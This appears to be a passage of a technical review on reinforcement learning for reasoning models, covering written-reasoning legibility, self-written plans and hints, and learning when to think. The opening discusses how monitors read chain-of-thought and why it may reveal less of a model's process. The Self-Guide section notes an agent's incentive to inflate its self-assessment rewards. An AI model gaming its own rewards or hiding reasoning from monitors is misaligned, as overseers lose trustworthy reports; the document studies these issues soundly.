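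Bad servers don't account for all illegible reasoning. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* notes that researchers have observed it in OpenAI's models but says it has been difficult to reproduce in open ones. The paper also warns about relying on language models to judge legibility. Jozdien had separately heard that his grader gave high illegibility scores to text that was merely hard to follow.

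The corrected evidence no longer shows that answer rewards turn R1's reasoning into gibberish, but it also doesn't show that they favor clear reasoning. A base model already writes readable text because it learned from text that people wrote for each other, and training on answer rewards may leave that readability mostly unchanged.

Readable text may also contain bad reasoning. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that correct answers to grade-school math problems often come after invalid reasoning, especially on harder problems, even when nothing in the setup pressures the model to make its reasoning look good.

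Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tested more directly whether answer rewards make reasoning more informative. They trained Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained on R1's responses, rewarding only accuracy and format. To measure how informative the reasoning was, they planted hints in test questions and had another model read the reasoning and judge whether the hints had an effect. The score is the share of real effects that this monitor detected, multiplied by the share of cases without an effect that it correctly identified. If both shares are 70%, the score is 0.49.

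| Training questions | Gain in steps 0–300 | Further change in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |
| Following instructions | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All types, including code | +0.15 | +0.09 |

Most of the improvement came early, and its size depended on the training questions. Accuracy didn't reliably rise with it. Xiong and colleagues link the improvement mainly to less varied responses and more attention to the prompt. They found no sign that the answers had come to depend more on the written reasoning, a change one would expect if training were selecting text because it was useful.

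A clear layout is therefore weak evidence that a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer. Written reasoning may show less of that process as models improve, because OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that base models that predict text better can also reason better without writing anything down.

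## Plans, hints and self-assessments the model writes for itself

A grader that checks only the final answer never scores the plans, hints and self-assessments a model writes along the way. Training can still improve them, because good ones lead to correct answers more often.

### How the reward reaches a plan

Suppose a model reads a question x, writes guidance z, and then writes a solution y that earns a reward R(y). The probability of the whole response is π(z | x) · π(y | x, z). The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the gradient of the expected reward J has a term for each part:

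∇J = E[R(y) · ∇ log π(z | x)] + E[R(y) · ∇ log π(y | x, z)]

The term with π(z | x) changes which guidance z the model writes, and the other term changes how well the model continues from z. The reward that reinforces z, averaged over all the solutions that could follow it, is V(z), the model's success rate after writing z.

Suppose plan A leads to a correct answer 60% of the time and plan B 20%, and the model picks each half the time. The average reward is 0.4, so a correct answer has an advantage of +0.6 and a wrong one −0.4, before any division by the standard deviation. The average advantage of each plan is

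plan A: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × (−0.4) = +0.2

plan B: 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × (−0.4) = −0.2

Training therefore makes plan A more common, but the signal is noisy. In groups with one rollout of each plan, A succeeds and B fails 48% of the time, and the reverse happens 8% of the time. In the other 44% of groups, both get the same reward and the model learns nothing.

This is the earlier equation for two competing formats, with plans in place of formats. The pressure to choose the better plan therefore also disappears once the model succeeds equally often with both. The equation doesn't require z to be a plan, and a full solution in its place would earn at least as much reward.

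### One model or two

Qu, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *RLAD*, addressed both problems by training two models. The first writes short "abstractions", such as a useful technique, a lemma or a warning about a common mistake, and the second uses them to solve the problem. The first model's reward for an abstraction is the solver's average success rate when using it. A judge model checks that the abstraction doesn't reveal the answer. To keep the solver from ignoring the abstractions, the researchers mixed in questions without abstractions and gave every answer to those questions a reward of zero.

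Qu and colleagues first fine-tuned the abstraction-writing model on abstractions from OpenAI's o4-mini, keeping only those that helped a weaker model solve the problem.

On AIME 2025, their Qwen3-1.7B solver scored 42.5% with abstractions and 38.0% without. The same model trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and no abstractions scored 37.9%, which fell to 34.9% when it received abstractions at test time. The solver apparently has to learn to use them. (The paper gives the improvement over DAPO on this test as 44%, but going from 37.9% to 42.5% is a relative gain of about 12%.)

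Qu and colleagues also tried training a single model both to propose abstractions and to solve problems with them. They first fine-tuned it briefly on examples, but during reinforcement learning it "very quickly" lost the ability to propose abstractions. They don't establish why. The model may have learned to solve the training problems about as well without good abstractions, so writing them would have earned it little extra reward.

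### Three designs

Three systems guide models in different ways. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Self-Guide, in which an agent assesses its progress before each action. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduces SAGE, in which a model turns reference solutions into hints for itself. *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Kong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to study a textbook while it works on a proof.

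| | Self-Guide | SAGE | Self-Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the guidance | The agent | The model, from a reference solution | The textbook's author; the model chooses what to read |
| Compulsory? | Yes, before every action | Only when every rollout fails | No |
| Present at test time? | Yes | No | Yes |
| What earns reward | Task success and, for part of training, the agent's own assessments | Correct answers | Correct proofs, with a bonus for consulting the book |

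### An assessment before every action

In Self-Guide, the agent responds to a fixed prompt with two lines, a brief reason and a label that rates its latest step as positive, neutral or negative. The agent then chooses its next action with this assessment in its context. Like the running summaries in MEM1, the assessment is a required part of the loop.

The same model writes the assessments and the actions, so the reward for completing the task trains both. At training step 40 of 100, the labels also start to count as rewards of +0.1, 0 and −0.1. Their weight rises to full strength by step 50, stays there until step 70 and falls to zero by step 80.

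The tests were household tasks in ALFWorld, science experiments in ScienceWorld and online shopping in WebShop, all in text. The success rates for Qwen3-1.7B were:

| Test | GRPO | With assessments | With assessments also used as rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 72.7% | 81.3% | 89.8% |
| ScienceWorld | 42.6% | 49.3% | 52.1% |
| WebShop | 32.0% | 49.2% | 56.3% |

For two larger models, the full method beat GRPO by 6 to 15 points. Part of the gain may come from the extra text the agent writes before each action, whatever that text contains. A baseline that wrote the same amount of free-form reasoning would test this.

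The agent performed better as the researchers took the assessments from later checkpoints while keeping the acting model fixed. This is more direct evidence that training improved the assessments.

An agent that rewards itself has an incentive to rate itself too highly. An ALFWorld episode can last 50 steps, so at full weight a failed episode with only positive labels would score 5, while a ten-step success with the same labels would score only 2. Introducing the label rewards at the start of training lowered WebShop success to 39.7%, from 49.2% without them. Wang, Wu and colleagues attribute this to unreliable early assessments, but inflated labels could have the same effect.

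### Hints that disappear after training

SAGE addresses questions that are too hard to teach anything. If a model solves a question with probability p, the chance that a group of G rollouts contains both correct and wrong answers is

1 − (1 − p)ᴳ − pᴳ

With eight rollouts per group and a 1% success rate, only 8% of groups provide a signal. A hint that raises the success rate to 30% increases that share to 94%. The share is highest at a 50% success rate, so a hint can also make the problem too easy.

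When every rollout fails, SAGE tries hints at up to three levels of detail. One example problem is to find the bases b above 9 in which 17 divides 97. The least detailed hint suggests writing both numbers in terms of b. The most detailed hint gives the expressions, b + 7 and 9b + 7, and suggests subtracting nine times the first from the second to leave a constant.

The update covers only the solution's tokens and has no term for π(z | x), so training never directly reinforces a hint for leading to a correct answer. The hints change during training only because an up-to-date copy of the model writes them.

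Liao and colleagues trained three models on 15,000 mathematics problems and tested them on six benchmarks without hints. Average accuracy rose from 21.9% with GRPO to 23.9% with SAGE for Llama-3.2-3B, from 41.1% to 42.3% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 68.7% to 70.0% for Qwen3-4B. These gains are small given that SAGE took 2.3 times as long to train as GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B. A faster version took 1.2 times as long as GRPO and kept about two-thirds of the gain for Qwen2.5-7B, but only about 15% for Qwen3-4B.

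### Hints from somewhere else

Earlier methods took hints from stronger models. In *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models*, Nath, Lau and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write hints based on human solutions. They also used the hints only when every rollout failed. The method improved average accuracy on mathematics by up to 4% over GRPO.

Liao and colleagues compared sources of hints directly by training Qwen3-4B on 4,500 very hard problems. Without hints, it averaged 54.1%.

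| Level of detail | Training steps | GPT-5's hints | Own hints, written before training | Own hints, updated during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 55.9% | 55.6% | 56.7% |
| 2 | 200 | 56.5% | 54.9% | 56.4% |
| 2 | 400 | 56.5% | 55.4% | 58.3% |
| 3 | 200 | 56.3% | 57.0% | 57.1% |

The case for self-written hints is fairly weak here. After 200 steps, the updated hints are less than a point ahead of GPT-5's at two levels and tied with them at the third. The only larger lead comes from one comparison at 400 steps. The model also needs a reference solution to write its hints, so it isn't discovering how to solve these problems unaided.

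Self-Guide gives a stronger reason to prefer guidance that changes with the model. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on assessments from Qwen3-32B, then used the fine-tuned model in reinforcement learning. It made training unstable when used as a reward and gave no lasting gain as guidance alone. They think assessments learned from a fixed set of episodes stop fitting the agent as its behavior changes.

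Outside guidance can work well when the solver isn't being trained, even if it comes from a weaker model. With abstractions from a model that Qu and colleagues trained to write them, o4-mini's accuracy rose from 80.4% to 85.8%.

### A textbook the model stopped opening

Despite its name, Self-Learning gives the model a mathematics textbook with each problem instead of having it write its own learning material. The researchers removed the exercises and their solutions from the textbook. The model can view the table of contents, search for keywords or read a section, and it writes reasoning between these actions.

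Kong and colleagues trained Intern-S2-Preview-35B on 4,557 proof problems and tested it on 626 others. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 79.5%. Training without a book reached 68.5%, and the best method that supplied relevant sections in advance reached 73.1%. Without the book at test time, the model trained to study still scored 71.7%, so more than half of its improvement didn't depend on having the book during the test.

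They also trained the model in the same setup with a reward for correct proofs alone:

| Reward | Accuracy | Responses that consult the book |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 51.5% | 36.9% |
| Correct proof | 74.9% | 6.7% |
| Correct proof and consultation bonus | 77.0% | 79.9% |
| The above, plus credit for useful consultations | 79.5% | 58.4% |

When rewarded only for correctness, the model almost stopped consulting the book, although learning to use it would have led to higher accuracy. Kong and colleagues suggest that the model needed the book less as it got better at proofs. Another likely reason is that it was initially bad at using the book. Before training, it solved 55.7% of problems without access to the book but only 51.5% with it. Like plan B in the earlier example, consulting the book became rarer during training before the model could learn to do it well.

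The bonus overrides this. A wrong proof earns −1, a correct one earns +1, and at the start of training a correct one that consulted the book earns +2. If the success rate is p with the book and q without it, consulting the book has the higher expected reward when

3p − 1 > 2q − 1, or p > ⅔q

The bonus later falls to 0.25, and p then has to be at least 89% of q. The model can therefore keep practicing with the book even when this makes it somewhat less accurate.

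### Most systems provide the slot

In most systems that train a model to write its own guidance, the researchers decide where the guidance goes, and the model learns only what to write there. Many also reward the model for writing it. *Plan Before Search* (2026) requires a plan between tags and rewards both the plan and the format when the answer is completely wrong. In *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026), another model adds plans to the example episodes, and a wrong answer with the right structure earns a reward of 0.2.

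*Knowing What to Solve Before How* (2026) adds a reward for following the initial "preplan", so that it isn't "decoratively produced but functionally ignored". The model could exploit this reward by writing a derivation as its preplan and then trivially following it, so a further penalty discourages this.

The choice of slot may matter less than one would expect. Taveekitworachai, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Prior Prompt Engineering for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with five different slots before the answer. Half the reward was for correctness and half for using the right tags. The table shows average accuracy on mathematics, coding and science tests:

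| Slot | Prompt only | After training |
|---|---|---|
| No slot | 40.6% | — |
| Reasoning | 39.3% | 47.0% |
| Plan | 37.9% | 45.6% |
| Code | 37.5% | 46.6% |
| Relevant knowledge | 40.2% | 44.0% |
| Examples | 26.1% | 47.6% |

Asking for a plan lowered accuracy before training. After training, the model that planned did slightly worse than the one with an ordinary reasoning slot. The highest average came from a prompt that told the model to use examples that didn't exist. The trained models scored closely enough that another run might change their order.

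### Planning without a slot

The best evidence for planning without a direct reward comes from Zeng and colleagues, whose main runs rewarded only correct answers. They used GPT-4o to label behaviors in responses to olympiad problems. The share of responses with subgoals rose four- to fivefold in the two smallest Qwen2.5 models but changed little in models that already reasoned step by step. In Mistral-Small-24B, checking and backtracking rose from nearly 0% of responses to about 50%.

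This is good evidence that outcome rewards can make such behavior much more common, but only moderate evidence about planning. Taveekitworachai and colleagues use a version of the same labeling scheme and describe subgoal setting as "generating intermediate steps", which would include almost any worked solution. A prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning would also encourage such steps.

The models had probably also seen plenty of planning in pretraining. Wang, Xu and colleagues, who counted planning phrases during training, think reinforcement learning rediscovers a structure the base model learned from human solutions. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) supports this by comparing two models on Countdown, a number puzzle. Qwen-2.5-3B already set subgoals and checked its work before reinforcement learning, and it improved far more than Llama-3.2-3B, which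 mostly lacked these behaviors. After a little fine-tuning on the behaviors, models that had lacked them also improved substantially with reinforcement learning.

None of these runs shows a model inventing a separate place for a plan or hint. In *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026), a model went beyond the planning format it had learned. Its fine-tuning examples contained at most two candidate plans, and reinforcement learning rewarded only completing the task. After reinforcement learning, the model sometimes rejected two plans and wrote a third. It also wrote a second plan only when the first had failed. Before, the first had failed in only 32% of the cases where it wrote a second. The model had already learned to write alternative plans from the examples, so the reward taught it when they were needed.

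## Whether a model can learn when to write out its reasoning

Written reasoning takes time and computing power, and many questions don't need it. An outcome-only reward doesn't account for this, so it does little to teach a model to reserve reasoning for the questions where it helps. Several research groups have therefore included the time or computation used in the training signal and trained models to choose between reasoning first and answering directly. Some of these methods shorten the average response by 40% or more, but it is less clear that the models choose the right questions to reason about.

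### When thinking pays

Let p_think and p_direct be a model's chances of answering a question correctly with and without thinking, and let c_think and c_direct be the lengths of the two responses in thousands of tokens. If λ is the price of a thousand tokens, in the same units as the reward for a correct answer, thinking pays when

p_think − p_direct > λ(c_think − c_direct)

Suppose λ is 0.05 per 1,000 tokens, a response with thinking takes 4,000 tokens, and a direct answer takes 200. To offset the penalty on the extra 3,800 tokens, thinking has to raise the chance of success by at least 0.05 × 3.8 = 0.19, or 19 percentage points.

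| Question | With thinking | Direct | Best choice at λ = 0.05 | Best choice at λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 97% | 95% | Direct | Think |
| Hard | 60% | 15% | Think | Think |
| Nearly hopeless | 5% | 2% | Direct | Think |

An outcome-only reward sets λ to zero, so the model does best by thinking about all three questions. At the table's value of λ, thinking about the hardest question, in the last row, isn't worth the tokens because it barely helps. Difficulty alone therefore doesn't determine when the model should think. If λ were above about 0.12, the model should answer all three directly.

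Outcome rewards can still teach a model to skip reasoning where it lowers accuracy. In *AdaThinking-E*, Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about documents. On DocVQA, a set of mostly simple lookups, the model scored 96.3% when forced to answer directly and 95.1% when forced to reason first. But where reasoning improves accuracy even slightly, the reward favors it. *ADaPT* (2026) reports that a model trained with GRPO used slow reasoning for almost every question, including the easy ones.

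A separate program can also decide whether reasoning is worth the extra computation. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) describes a router that predicts how much reasoning would help with a query and turns it on only if the prediction exceeds a threshold.

### Longer answers to solved questions

During Ring-Zero's training, Tang and colleagues found that responses kept getting longer even for simple questions that the model already answered correctly on its first attempt. In a test on the smaller model, raising the length limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average response length but barely improved the reward.

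Tang and colleagues call this "length inertia" and attribute it to the first-stage loss, which doesn't divide by response length. When they added the division, lengths stayed flat. The missing division can't be the whole explanation, because Liu and colleagues also removed it to correct GRPO's length bias, and their correction reduced late growth in response length.

If every rollout for a question is correct and well formatted, that question produces no update. Longer responses to it must therefore come from updates on other questions, probably harder ones where extra text helped. Some of the growth in length could also come from a changing sample, since a better model gets harder questions right on its first attempt, which adds them to the sample.

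In the last stage of training, Tang and colleagues gave the model three levels of effort, each with its own length limit and system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation).

| Effort | Average length in tokens | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 2,353 | 68.8% |
| Medium | 8,085 | 90.8% |
| High | 20,817 | 91.4% |

The lengths are averages for each level, so they may not match AIME 2026 exactly. Using these averages, moving from low to medium is worthwhile if the penalty per thousand tokens is below about 0.038, and moving from medium to high is worthwhile only if it is below about 0.0005.

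Tang and colleagues describe this as adaptive reasoning, but whoever writes the system prompt chooses the level. A user who sets it to high gets long responses to easy questions too, unless the model has learned to stop early at that level.

### Training the choice

To let the model decide whether to write out its reasoning, researchers usually make the first token of the response select a mode. In *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2026) separate the choice of mode from the text that follows, much like a plan and its solution, but with a single token as the plan. If the reward includes a length penalty, the earlier equation for two competing formats applies to each question with that penalty subtracted. Training then favors thinking exactly when it improves the expected reward for the answer by more than it adds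 to the penalty, so ordinary reinforcement learning could in principle learn this rule.

Before it has done any reasoning, the model has to choose whether to write it out. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) finds this harder than deciding when to stop reasoning already under way, because the model has less information.

Methods that teach a model when to write out its reasoning spread in 2025. *Thinkless* (2025) taught a model two control tokens, one by imitating a reasoning model and the other by imitating an ordinary instruction-following model. It then used reinforcement learning to train the choice between them, with a separate term in the training objective for the control token so that the thousands of tokens after it wouldn't outweigh it. *Think Only When You Need with Large Hybrid-Reasoning Models* (2025) is another early method that used reinforcement learning for this purpose.

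Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, skipped the fine-tuning stage and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to begin with one of three words: NoThink, Short or Long. The reward for a correct answer depends on both the mode and the length:

| Tokens after the mode word | NoThink | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1.25 | 1.18 | 1.00 |
| 800 | 1.14 | 1.14 | 1.00 |
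| 3,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Each mode therefore earns the highest reward over a different range of lengths. During training, an answer also counted as wrong if it came after 1,024 tokens in NoThink or 3,000 in Short. Without these limits, the model could choose NoThink and still reason at length.

Training cut the model's average response from 4,796 tokens to 2,811 and lowered its score on MATH-500 from 79.6% to 78.2%. Kassenaar and colleagues also trained models that used only one mode. Those models would have needed 27% more tokens to match the accuracy of the model that chose between modes, so choosing between modes did more than shorten every response.

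### Why one mode takes over

The main practical problem is collapse, where the model learns to use the same mode for every question. As with competing formats, a small advantage for one mode can drive the other out of the rollouts, even if the other would have worked better on some questions.

Collapsing to one mode is the right outcome if that mode is best for every question. Kassenaar and colleagues first tried two modes on Countdown, a number puzzle, and the model settled on one within 30 to 50 steps in every configuration. Correct solutions took only about 300 tokens at both difficulty levels, and extra tokens didn't help on the puzzles the model failed to solve. The bonus for the short mode determined which mode the model settled on. When thinking helps about equally on every question, the model can't learn a useful distinction between the modes, whatever the bonus.

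A model can also collapse into always or never writing out its reasoning, even when it would be useful to distinguish between cases. When Wang and colleagues applied ordinary GRPO to their document model, it quickly stopped writing out its reasoning altogether. They attribute this to GRPO's division by response length.

That explanation is incomplete. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so if the thinking responses have a positive average advantage, the direct ones have a negative average. Dividing by length changes how strongly each set of responses affects the mode token, but both still favor thinking, at least if correctness doesn't depend on length within each mode. The model's behavior before reinforcement learning is a more likely contributor. It used thinking on only 9% to 10% of the questions in two tests, and thinking helped little with the simpler documents. Updates on questions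 about those documents could have made thinking rarer on harder questions too, because both use the same weights.

Another problem is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so even a tiny bonus for direct responses strongly discourages correct reasoning on questions the model always gets right. Suppose five responses to an easy question are all correct, and the three that answer without reasoning get a bonus of 0.1. The rewards are 1.1, 1.1, 1.1, 1 and 1, so each direct response gets an advantage of +0.73 and each reasoning response gets −1.10. A bonus of 0.001 would give practically the same advantages. Kassenaar and colleagues removed the division for this reason.

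### Protecting correct reasoning

Xu and colleagues avoid the same problem by computing advantages from correctness alone, then adding a small bonus, δ, to the advantages of correct direct responses. A correct response with thinking therefore never gets a negative advantage. In the example, the thinking responses get an advantage of 0 and the direct ones get δ.

Xu and colleagues also reduced the effect of response length on token weight. Under GRPO, each token in a 200-token response has 20 times the weight of a token in a 4,000-token response with the same advantage. They raised this ratio to the power β, and their best value, 0.4, reduced it to about 3.3. They then multiplied the weight of the mode token by 10. Without this multiplication, the share of questions the model thought about hardly changed.

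Before the reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the base models on about 600,000 examples of each mode. The results for Qwen2.5-7B show what each stage added, with the share of direct answers in brackets:

| Test | Always think | Always direct | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 90.6% | 75.1% | 86.3% (45.2%) | 92.4% (77.6%) |
| AIME 2024 | 65.6% | 25.5% | 50.9% (42.5%) | 69.2% (12.5%) |
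| AIME 2025 | 59.3% | 20.2% | 44.2% (40.4%) | 64.6% (9.6%) |

After fine-tuning, the model chose direct answers about equally often on all three tests. Reinforcement learning then trained it to choose them more often on some tests than on others. Its average MATH-500 response was 3,403 tokens, compared with 8,309 when it always wrote out its reasoning.

The final model was more accurate than the one that always wrote out its reasoning, so learning when to do so probably wasn't the only improvement. If the answers in each mode had stayed the same, choosing between modes could have raised accuracy only on questions where direct answers were more accurate. Reinforcement learning may also have improved the answers within each mode.

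The direct answers were also long, averaging 1,890 tokens on MATH-500 and about 10,000 on AIME for the model that always answered directly. That model must have been writing out much of its working after the empty think block. In practice, then, a model deciding whether to use the think block was choosing between writing some reasoning and writing much more.

### A price that depends on the question

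Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ada-RS*, make reasoning more expensive on questions that the model usually solves. The reward is

1 if correct, else 0, minus α · s · t

where t is the number of sentences of reasoning and s is the share of sampled responses to the question that are correct. With α at 0.01, 20 sentences cost 0.2 if the model always solves the question, but only 0.05 if it solves it a quarter of the time.

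The software samples equal numbers of responses with thinking on and off, then pairs better responses with worse ones. It keeps each pair with probability

exp((Δ − Δ_max) / β)

Here Δ is the difference in reward within the pair, and Δ_max is the largest difference for that question. With β at 0.1, a pair whose difference is 0.3 below the largest has a 5% chance of being kept, so training concentrates on the pairs with the largest differences. One version of the method trains on these pairs with direct preference optimization, which makes the better response more likely relative to the worse one.

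Ge and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to choose software tools for an online shop. The model wrote out its reasoning in 6.1% of cases, chose the correct tool call 89.2% of the time and wrote 88 tokens on average. The training included an extra term that directly raises the probability of the better response. Without this term, the model wrote out its reasoning every time and accuracy fell to 63.8%.

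A thinking rate of 6.1% could mean that the model had learned to find the few requests that need reasoning, or that training had made direct answers good enough for nearly all of them. Forcing the trained model to answer every request in each mode would distinguish these explanations. The experiment also covers only one model and one kind of task.

### Trying both modes on the same question

Fang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Switch-Reasoner*, measure the benefit of thinking directly. They trained models to answer questions about images, and treated thinking as a tool that the model can call before answering. For each training question, the software also forces the current model to produce several responses in each mode and calculates

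Δ = success rate with thinking − success rate without

If Δ is large enough, the model gets extra reward for choosing to think and loses reward for answering directly. These adjustments reverse if direct answers are reliable and clearly better. If the comparison is unclear, the model gets no extra reward for either choice. Forcing the model to use both modes still gives training information about a mode the model has nearly stopped choosing.

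A second mechanism works on whole batches. If one mode is more accurate but the model underuses it, the software reduces the reward for the other mode in the next batch. It also penalizes a mode that the model uses almost exclusively, even if that mode is more accurate.

| Qwen3-VL-4B | Mathematics | General questions | All 11 tasks | Share with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to think always | 71.9 | 64.8 | 70.7 | 100% |
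| Trained to answer directly | 43.4 | 64.1 | 65.0 | 0% |
| Switch-Reasoner | 67.2 | 68.3 | 71.6 | 51.5% |

The 8B version wrote out its reasoning on 37.7% of the questions and scored 72.2 overall, compared with 71.9 for the model that always did so. Both versions scored nearly five points lower on mathematics than the models that always wrote out their reasoning. They made up for this on the general questions, where they scored higher than either fixed mode.

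### Exploring first, deciding later

Wang and colleagues prevent collapse by controlling the entropy H of the mode token, the same measure used earlier for planning phrases. It is 1 when the two modes are equally likely and 0.29 when one has a probability of 95%. The main part of the reward for the mode token is

w · [(1 − a) · H + a · (1 − H)]

where a rises from nearly 0 to nearly 1 during training. The model therefore first earns reward for being undecided, which keeps both modes in the rollouts, and later for being decisive. The weight w is generally larger for the mode with the higher accuracy on that question. The rest of the response gets a separate reward for correctness and format.

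Leaving out either phase made the results worse:

| Entropy that earns reward | ChartQA accuracy | ChartQA thinking | OCR-Reasoning accuracy | OCR-Reasoning thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High throughout | 88.1% | 75.6% | 23.7% | 48.4% |
| Low throughout | 87.8% | 0% | 18.7% | 0% |
| High, then low | 89.1% | 24.3% | 26.5% | 61.9% |

ChartQA contains fairly easy questions about charts, and OCR-Reasoning is much harder. When entropy stayed high throughout, the model wrote out its reasoning more often on the easier questions, and when entropy stayed low, it never did so.

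Comparing modes within ordinary rollouts can be unreliable. Suppose 13 of 15 thinking responses are correct and the only direct response is correct. The direct mode then has the higher accuracy, 100% against 87%, but its figure is based on a single response. Wang and colleagues add a term that favors the mode the model already prefers when both are accurate. Switch-Reasoner avoids this problem by sampling each mode equally often.

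### Difficulty or need

The usual evidence that models can learn when to write out their reasoning is that they do so more often on harder questions. *When2Think* (2026) reports that its model wrote out its reasoning for roughly 20% of the easiest MATH-500 questions, over 70% of the hardest, and every AIME question. The model that Kassenaar and colleagues trained likewise used its shorter modes mainly on easy questions, and its answers in those modes were more accurate than its long ones.

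These results show that the models can recognize difficulty, but not that thinking helped on the questions where they chose it. Under the cost rule, a nearly hopeless question is difficult but doesn't need thinking. Some training methods still teach the model to think about such questions. Wang and colleagues steer the model toward thinking when both modes have low accuracy, and in Ada-RS the penalty for reasoning approaches zero as the success rate does. Switch-Reasoner compares the two modes directly, so its training signal better reflects whether a question needs thinking.

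In *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) report a counterexample, a model that learned to think less often on the benchmark where thinking had helped it more. Their method samples eight responses per question with thinking and eight without, but trains only the token that selects the mode, which takes about 2% of the computation of an earlier method. After training, Exaone4-1.2B, one of the models they tested, used thinking on 25.5% of MATH-500 questions and 21.9% of AIME 2024 questions, although before training, thinking had raised its accuracy by 15 points on MATH-500 and 32 points on AIME 2024.

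A simple test is to compare a trained model with a coin toss that chooses thinking equally often. Qwen3-8B scored 25.4% on AIME 2024 when it always answered directly and 74.4% when it always thought. A coin toss that chose thinking 56.4% of the time would therefore score

25.4 + 0.564 × (74.4 − 25.4) = 53.0%

The trained model thought at the same rate and scored 52.9%. The comparison for all three tests and models is:

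| Model | Test | Share with thinking | Coin toss | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | MATH-500 | 31.8% | 78.8% | 79.5% |
| | AIME 2024 | 93.8% | 43.5% | 43.8% |
| | AIME 2025 | 96.3% | 37.1% | 31.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 25.0% | 87.2% | 90.5% |
| | AIME 2024 | 56.4% | 53.0% | 52.9% |
| | AIME 2025 | 53.1% | 44.2% | 42.5% |
| Exaone4-1.2B | MATH-500 | 25.5% | 79.5% | 83.5% |
| | AIME 2024 | 21.9% | 28.9% | 33.8% |
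| | AIME 2025 | 23.3% | 21.9% | 27.3% |

The coin toss uses each model's accuracy before training, so the table is only a rough guide. Still, neither Qwen model clearly selected the right questions to think about within the AIME tests. The smaller one learned that AIME questions generally need more thought than MATH-500 questions. Exaone may have chosen better within each test, but it thought so rarely that its AIME 2024 accuracy was 20 points lower than with constant thinking.

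One possible reason is that Kim and colleagues calculate the advantage by comparing a question's success rate in one mode with the batch average for that mode. An easy question can therefore get a positive advantage in both modes, and a hard question a negative advantage in both, even if thinking helps much more with the hard one. Comparing the two modes on the same question would show more directly whether thinking helps.

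### Simple routers and new subjects

Switch-Reasoner does better in the same test. Choosing at random when to think, at the same rate as Switch-Reasoner, would score 67.9 with the 4B models and 68.1 with the 8B models, about four points lower than Switch-Reasoner. This comparison is fairer because the two fixed-mode models were also trained with GRPO.

A simple rule based on subject comes closer to matching Switch-Reasoner. The published averages imply that two of the 11 tasks are mathematical. Using the model that always thinks for those two and the direct model for the other nine would give overall scores of about 70.2 and 70.4, less than two points below Switch-Reasoner. Much of the benefit therefore comes from recognizing mathematics, which may require little judgment about individual questions. The rest comes mainly from the general questions.

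Xu and colleagues compared their method with RouteLLM, a trained router that chooses between separate thinking and direct models. Assuming these were the two 7B models in their table, RouteLLM beat a coin toss between them by 10 points on MATH-500 but by only two or three on AIME. It chose direct answers for about 30% of AIME questions, compared with about 10% for Xu and colleagues' model. Their model was also more accurate, but its answers had probably improved within each mode, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of routing.

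An even simpler router has a model judge each question before answering it. In *HRBench* (2026), a benchmark for such methods, the model classifies each problem with its thinking mode off and chooses full thinking, no thinking or a limited number of tokens. A fair test of trained selection would compare the trained selector with this kind of router, giving both the same two response modes.

Results on new subjects are mixed. Xu and colleagues used only mathematics for reinforcement learning, but their model scored 50.4% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 47.5% for constant thinking. It answered 31.3% of the questions directly and used about half as many tokens. Kim and colleagues' Qwen3-8B, trained on mathematical questions, lost only 3.4 points on GPQA but 14.1 on programming problems, yet it used thinking for a smaller share of the programming problems than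 of the GPQA questions.

*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) finds that a model's first few tokens tend to commit it to a style of reasoning, apparently based on weak or misleading cues. By default, the models reasoned at length about simple factual questions, such as the capital of France. On arithmetic with altered rules, they tended to reason straight through without checking their work, and making them start with a word such as "Okay" raised performance by up to 60%.

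### Reasoning without a request

A model may also write out its reasoning when the prompt asks it not to. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) asked 29 open models for only the final answer and switched off any built-in reasoning mode. They counted an answer as long if it had more than 16 tokens.

| Test | Long answers | Long answers that contained reasoning |
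|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 43% | 63% |
| MATH-500 | 43% | 68% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 32% | 44% |

At most 1% of the short answers contained reasoning. Multiplying the two columns suggests the models reasoned in just over a quarter of their answers on the mathematics tests and in about 14% on BIG-Bench Hard, which covers logic and language. Even when told not to show working "under any circumstances", the models gave long answers a third of the time.

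This extra text appeared to help. When the models gave long answers to MATH-500 questions, 38.0% were correct. Accuracy on the same questions was 17.7% when Ariel and colleagues began the answer for the model and cut it off after 16 tokens, and 46.9% when they explicitly asked the model to reason step by step.

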